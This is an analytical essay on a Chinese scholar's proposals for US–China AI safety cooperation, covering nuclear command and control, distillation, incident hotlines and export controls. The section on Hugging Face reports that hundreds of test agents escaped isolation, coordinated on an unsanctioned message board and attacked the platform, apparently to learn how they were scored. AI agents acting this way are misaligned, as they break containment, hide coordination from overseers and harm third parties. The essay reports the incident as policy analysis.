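The 2022 American policy covers both the president's decision and the information that reaches the president. The statement with Xi mentions only the decision, so it doesn't cover AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues identify three main uses for AI in NC3: warning of attacks, choosing and tracking targets, and helping leaders to decide.

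Suppose instead that, in the invented example, A's system mistakes a routine rocket launch for a nuclear attack. It sends a confident report to A's president, who has ten minutes to decide and orders a nuclear strike. A followed the wording of the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision, but that decision rested on the machine's mistake. Sun had warned in the joint publication that human oversight often amounts to formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

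Something similar nearly happened in 1983, when a partly automated Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a disaster because he doubted the machine and judged the report a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries that people under extreme pressure will trust AI too much. He adds that the error could begin outside the nuclear system, for example in an intelligence report written with AI. A leader might then rely on AI without knowing it.

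AI could also reduce false alarms. It can compare large amounts of sensor data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to think. But Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises, so engineers have little real data to train a system for the next one. A system that works well on ordinary days may still fail in a nuclear crisis.

It is unclear how much AI is already used in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, although he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. RSIS wrote a month later that China and the United States were both exploring direct integration. Saalman, also at SIPRI, lists many systems connected with nuclear forces that appear to use AI, including Chinese early-warning platforms and American diagnostic tools. Her survey relies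 partly on media and industry reports, so it is better evidence of where AI is spreading than of its role in decisions. She found that the United States publishes far more than China about AI and nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to compare what the two countries mean by human control.

China's later wording adds to the uncertainty. On 27 November 2025, nine days after CISS posted Xiao's argument, Beijing published a white paper on arms control. It called for human control over all "relevant weapons systems" but, as Saalman notes, did not explicitly apply the principle to nuclear weapons. The phrase, which dates from a 2021 Chinese paper, could cover more than the Biden–Xi statement does, or it could leave Beijing free to decide which systems are relevant. The white paper neither withdraws nor strengthens the 2024 commitment.

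Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead cause another difficulty. The United States promises human control over nuclear weapons but requires only "human judgement" for conventional ones, and it is not obvious which standard applies to these missiles. Sun argued that separating the two kinds of delivery system is often technically impossible. He wanted governments to have better ways to tell, during a crisis, whether a system has failed or an attack is under way.

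Xiao appears to have published little in English on nuclear weapons. Apart from the passage on Biden and Xi, she has mainly used nuclear agreements as examples of what rivals can achieve. The 2026 articles on her China-US Focus author page deal with AI relations and safety.

Sun made the more detailed nuclear proposals from CISS. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he suggested that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and then extend it to other strategic weapons. He also wanted the two countries to break nuclear systems into steps, identify the risks at each one and agree on what AI must not do. He considered a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thought governments should also weigh AI's benefits. Kahl had proposed a narrower addition in 2025, a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's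 NC3.

Sun's step-by-step approach addresses the gap in the Biden–Xi statement, but two of the three countries he wanted to recruit had already gone further than that statement. As Shanahan points out, Britain, France and the United States promised in a 2022 UN paper to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did not mention AI, but their wording would cover a warning system that informs a president. If China adopted the same wording, that would be a bigger advance than if Britain or France supported the weaker 2024 statement.

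## Her 2026 case for US–China cooperation on AI safety

Xiao made her case for cooperation on AI safety while the US and Chinese governments were trying to restart official talks. They had met on AI only once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to American accounts, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls.

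Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao describes the result as an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue, but Lim and Kok write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the two sides did not formalise the idea at the time. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman says the first session took place in September, within a round of trade talks. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

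During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two sides agreed to hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

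It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a later interview in which Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement as applying to a "major military operation", which is much narrower because it would leave smaller operations to AI. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

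### From development aid to shared danger

In April 2025, before safety became her main reason for cooperation, Xiao wrote in the online magazine China-US Focus that China and the United States should help developing nations build AI capacity and narrow the digital divide. That September she examined the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and saw in it the ideas of the "tech right", such as innovation without prior permission and opposition to "woke" AI.

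Shared danger gives rivals a stronger reason to work together than development aid does, because each can train foreign engineers without the other and may prefer to. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026), Xiao wrote that the United States and China might never be partners in AI but had a responsibility not to contribute jointly to systemic or even existential risk.

She recalls that Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences for much of the past decade, where they discussed algorithms, safety and ethics. Washington then came to see AI as a matter of national security, and officials began to judge any joint project by whether it helped the other side. Her account is uneven because she describes what American policy documents call for but, on the Chinese side, mostly describes how China perceives the United States. She says little about what Beijing did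 to create the distrust.

Xiao's next article on safety, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), came out days before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. She drew on the International AI Safety Report to warn that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier and helps attackers find software flaws, and that it could give small groups biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. She argued that neither country would gain from this, and that experts on both sides of the unofficial talks had similar worries.

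CISS reprinted the article as the first chapter of a June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues on AI in the two countries. Xiao wanted the governments to explore confidence-building measures for military AI, but Sun Chenghao, in the next chapter, advised them to develop the principles they already shared and not to rush into detailed military talks. He saw more room for cooperation in civilian work, such as assessing the risk of losing control of advanced systems, forecasting disasters and preparing for unemployment. He hoped the two countries would come to see each other as "co-risk bearers".

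### The dispute over distillation

Between the March and May articles, Xiao wrote about distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains another model to give similar answers. The new model can perform nearly as well as the stronger one at much lower cost.

Shortly after a US House committee accused China of buying and stealing its way to advanced AI, Xiao responded in the South China Morning Post with *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She argued that distillation is common, that its legal status is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods on each other. She thought Washington had turned a technical and commercial dispute into a security question partly because China was catching up. She also feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would become gatekeepers that could keep out rivals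 and leave developing countries dependent on them.

The US objects to distillation mainly because it is done without consent and on a large scale. Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns", probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

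Xiao defends distillation but does not answer the complaint about consent. A company can distil its own model and still object when a competitor distils that model against its terms. She does not say whether Chinese companies did this, only that the belief that they did shapes US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Outsiders can hardly check, because the companies hold the records of who asked their models what. Her warning about developing countries also depends on much wider restrictions, since a rule against using American models to train competitors would not stop a hospital in Nairobi from using one.

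### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao's main argument for safety cooperation is that governments may mistake an AI failure for an attack. She gives the fullest version in an undated chapter, *Beyond the AI Race* (Xiao). In her scenario, one country's AI system fails because of a technical error, biased data or an unexpected interaction with another system. The failure affects the other country, whose officials can see the damage but not the cause. They already suspect their rival, so they assume it acted on purpose. Because AI systems act quickly, the officials may have to respond before anyone has found the fault.

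In a hypothetical case, an American company tests an AI agent that looks for weak points in computer networks, and a configuration error lets the agent reach a Chinese power company. Engineers there see a skilled intruder probing the electricity grid from American servers. Military reconnaissance could look exactly the same. If Beijing responds by breaking into an American grid, Washington sees an unprovoked attack.

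American experts share this concern. In September 2026, members of a US–China expert dialogue warned that AI interference with a nuclear command network, or a military cyber operation launched by AI, could leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

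The argument does not depend on very advanced AI or on either government wanting a conflict. Ordinary software can also cause damage that looks deliberate, so the danger is not entirely new. AI agents increase the danger because they can take many steps nobody ordered, which makes an accident look more like a plan.

### How much trust the talks need

Xiao's statements about trust seem to conflict. In November 2025, commenting on Sisson's model, she called rebuilding basic mutual trust the only viable way forward. In March 2026 she called "strategic mutual trust" in AI unrealistic and wrote that cooperation should aim "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". In September 2026 she wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that progress in official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

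Much of the conflict disappears if she means two kinds of trust. Strategic trust would be confidence in the other country's long-term aims, such as a Chinese belief that Washington does not want to hold China back. Minimum confidence could be much narrower, and enemies can have it without strategic trust. Each side would need to believe that the other will answer an urgent call, describe an accident honestly and not use the talks mainly to gather intelligence.

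But she did change her emphasis. In her March article, she wrote that Chinese diplomats usually treat trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western governments expect to build it through rules and transparency. She thought AI was changing the Chinese view, because a system that escapes control can harm both countries whether or not they trust each other. Her own position in November 2025 had been close to the traditional Chinese one. She moved away from it in March and partly returned to it by September. She no longer asks the governments to repair the relationship first, but she still thinks they need some confidence before they can make much progress.

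Others disagree about whether cooperation requires trust. Sun told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Singer (2026) also argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. But George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects substantive cooperation "only after mutual trust is built".

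A calculation supports Xiao's September position. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion from the United States is equally likely to be an attack or an accident, and an American official calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would be just as likely to make that call after an attack, the Chinese learn nothing, and the chance of an attack remains 50%. If Washington would always call after an accident but would lie after only one attack in four, the chance falls to 20%. The call helps only if the Chinese think the Americans are more likely to make it after an accident than after an attack. Evidence that Chinese officials could check for themselves, such as technical records of what the agent did, would reduce the need for trust.

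### Her September 2026 programme

In an article that CISS posted on 3 September, Xiao turned these arguments into an agenda for the official talks. She thought the two countries were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety and security. Her evidence included a June executive order and memorandum from Trump and a July speech in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. This agreement may be weaker than it looks, because a government that treats AI as a matter of national security may be worried mainly about the other government.

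She used the International AI Safety Report's three groups of risks, as she had in 2025, but this time she proposed specific measures for each.

| Risk | Measures she suggests | How she sees the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | Lists of protected infrastructure and unacceptable cyber activities; compatible ways of marking AI-generated content; joint work against deepfakes and fraud | Perhaps the most promising area and the clearest chance for early cooperation |
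| Malfunction of advanced AI | Closer agreement on testing, incident reporting and responsible release; a regular technical working group; safe places for scientists to meet | Some agreement is possible despite competition |
| Systemic risks | Cooperation on protecting children, on jobs and on education | Perhaps the least sensitive area, and so the easiest place to show goodwill |

Xiao calls misuse the most promising area for cooperation but systemic risks the easiest. On systemic risks, China and the United States could quickly compare ways of protecting children from harmful chatbots, because neither would give up a military or commercial advantage. But each could also protect its children alone. Cooperation on misuse is harder but could achieve more, because a hacker or terrorist who uses AI can threaten both countries from a third country.

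Her measures against misuse don't always fit the problem. A criminal gang will ignore a voluntary list of forbidden targets. Such a list makes more sense as a promise between governments not to attack each other's hospitals or power stations, which is a more sensitive subject than she suggests. She also calls biological misuse a logical starting point but offers no measure specific to it. The two governments could, for example, compare how they test whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen, though they would have to withhold the dangerous details.

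Xiao wants scientists to be able to disagree openly about AI malfunctions without risking their careers or future travel, if necessary by meeting online or in third countries. Part of this agenda has since reached the official talks. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Many experts had recommended such exchanges, so his remark is not evidence that he took the idea from Xiao.

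### Emergency contacts and the Hugging Face break-in

Xiao's most practical proposal is for government agencies in both countries to name emergency contact points for AI. The agencies would tell each other about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events and failures that affect critical infrastructure. She would start with contact points because both governments still lack the capacity for more, and later develop them into a fuller crisis system.

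She adds that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups know most about the risks of advanced AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. An official who answers an emergency call may therefore have the power to act but not know what happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Xiao wrote that "an OpenAI agent" had reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

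Xiao therefore understated the incident, and its full scale supports her argument better. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of programs from an American company working together, and might not have believed that the break-in was only an attempt to understand a test.

She also wrote that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the break-in, and took this as a sign that international cooperation is important. But defenders can download and run an open model themselves, so its use would show that Chinese technology can help an American platform, not that the two countries can manage a crisis together.

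If contact points had existed, OpenAI would first have had to notice the break-in and inform the US government, which could then have called Beijing. On the first day, an American official might have been able to say only that a company's test had gone wrong and which servers the agents were using. That would still have helped, because Chinese officials could have blocked the servers and waited for an explanation. METR's account of the agents' motive came out the following month, too late for a decision that has to be made in minutes or hours.

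Xiao's proposal gives more detail about the call between governments than about how companies would first report an incident. She asks for better channels between policymakers and experts but doesn't say when a company would have to report, or to whom. Each government could set such rules without the other's agreement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the official alert plan also lacks a role for private companies.

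He also questioned whether the two countries would use the system effectively. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular practice calls would test whether someone answers, but not whether that person would be allowed to speak frankly in a real crisis.

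### Sanctions and the missing Chinese agenda

Xiao criticised both governments in September. She said Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. She wrote that Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published a clear agenda or specific objectives, so the United States has shaped much of the discussion. Her criticism of Beijing is mild but goes further than in her July CGTN article.

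Events later that month supported her case. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States proposed the alert system and that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua still called the subject artificial intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi's appeal shows that China wants to talk about safety, but it does not set out a detailed agenda.

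Xiao also asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, because she was concerned about a cycle of retaliation. For example, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". In another case she cited, China's vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

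Washington did not follow her advice. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The meeting still went ahead and, by Bessent's account, produced the understanding on military decisions. The September talks had also gone ahead, less than two weeks after the US agencies made their distillation accusation. New restrictions evidently do not always stop the two sides from meeting, though they may make officials less willing to share anything useful when they meet.

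Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued in July 2026 that export controls should be kept out of AI talks. This is partly compatible with Xiao's request, because Washington could refuse to bargain over its existing controls and still delay new ones until a meeting was over. But a regular pause would give Beijing a reason to ask for more meetings, since each one would postpone further restrictions. Trump and Xi have met three times since May and plan a fourth meeting in December. If AI talks accompanied each meeting and Washington paused new restrictions for a month beforehand, the pauses would cover about three of the seven months between the first meeting and the last.
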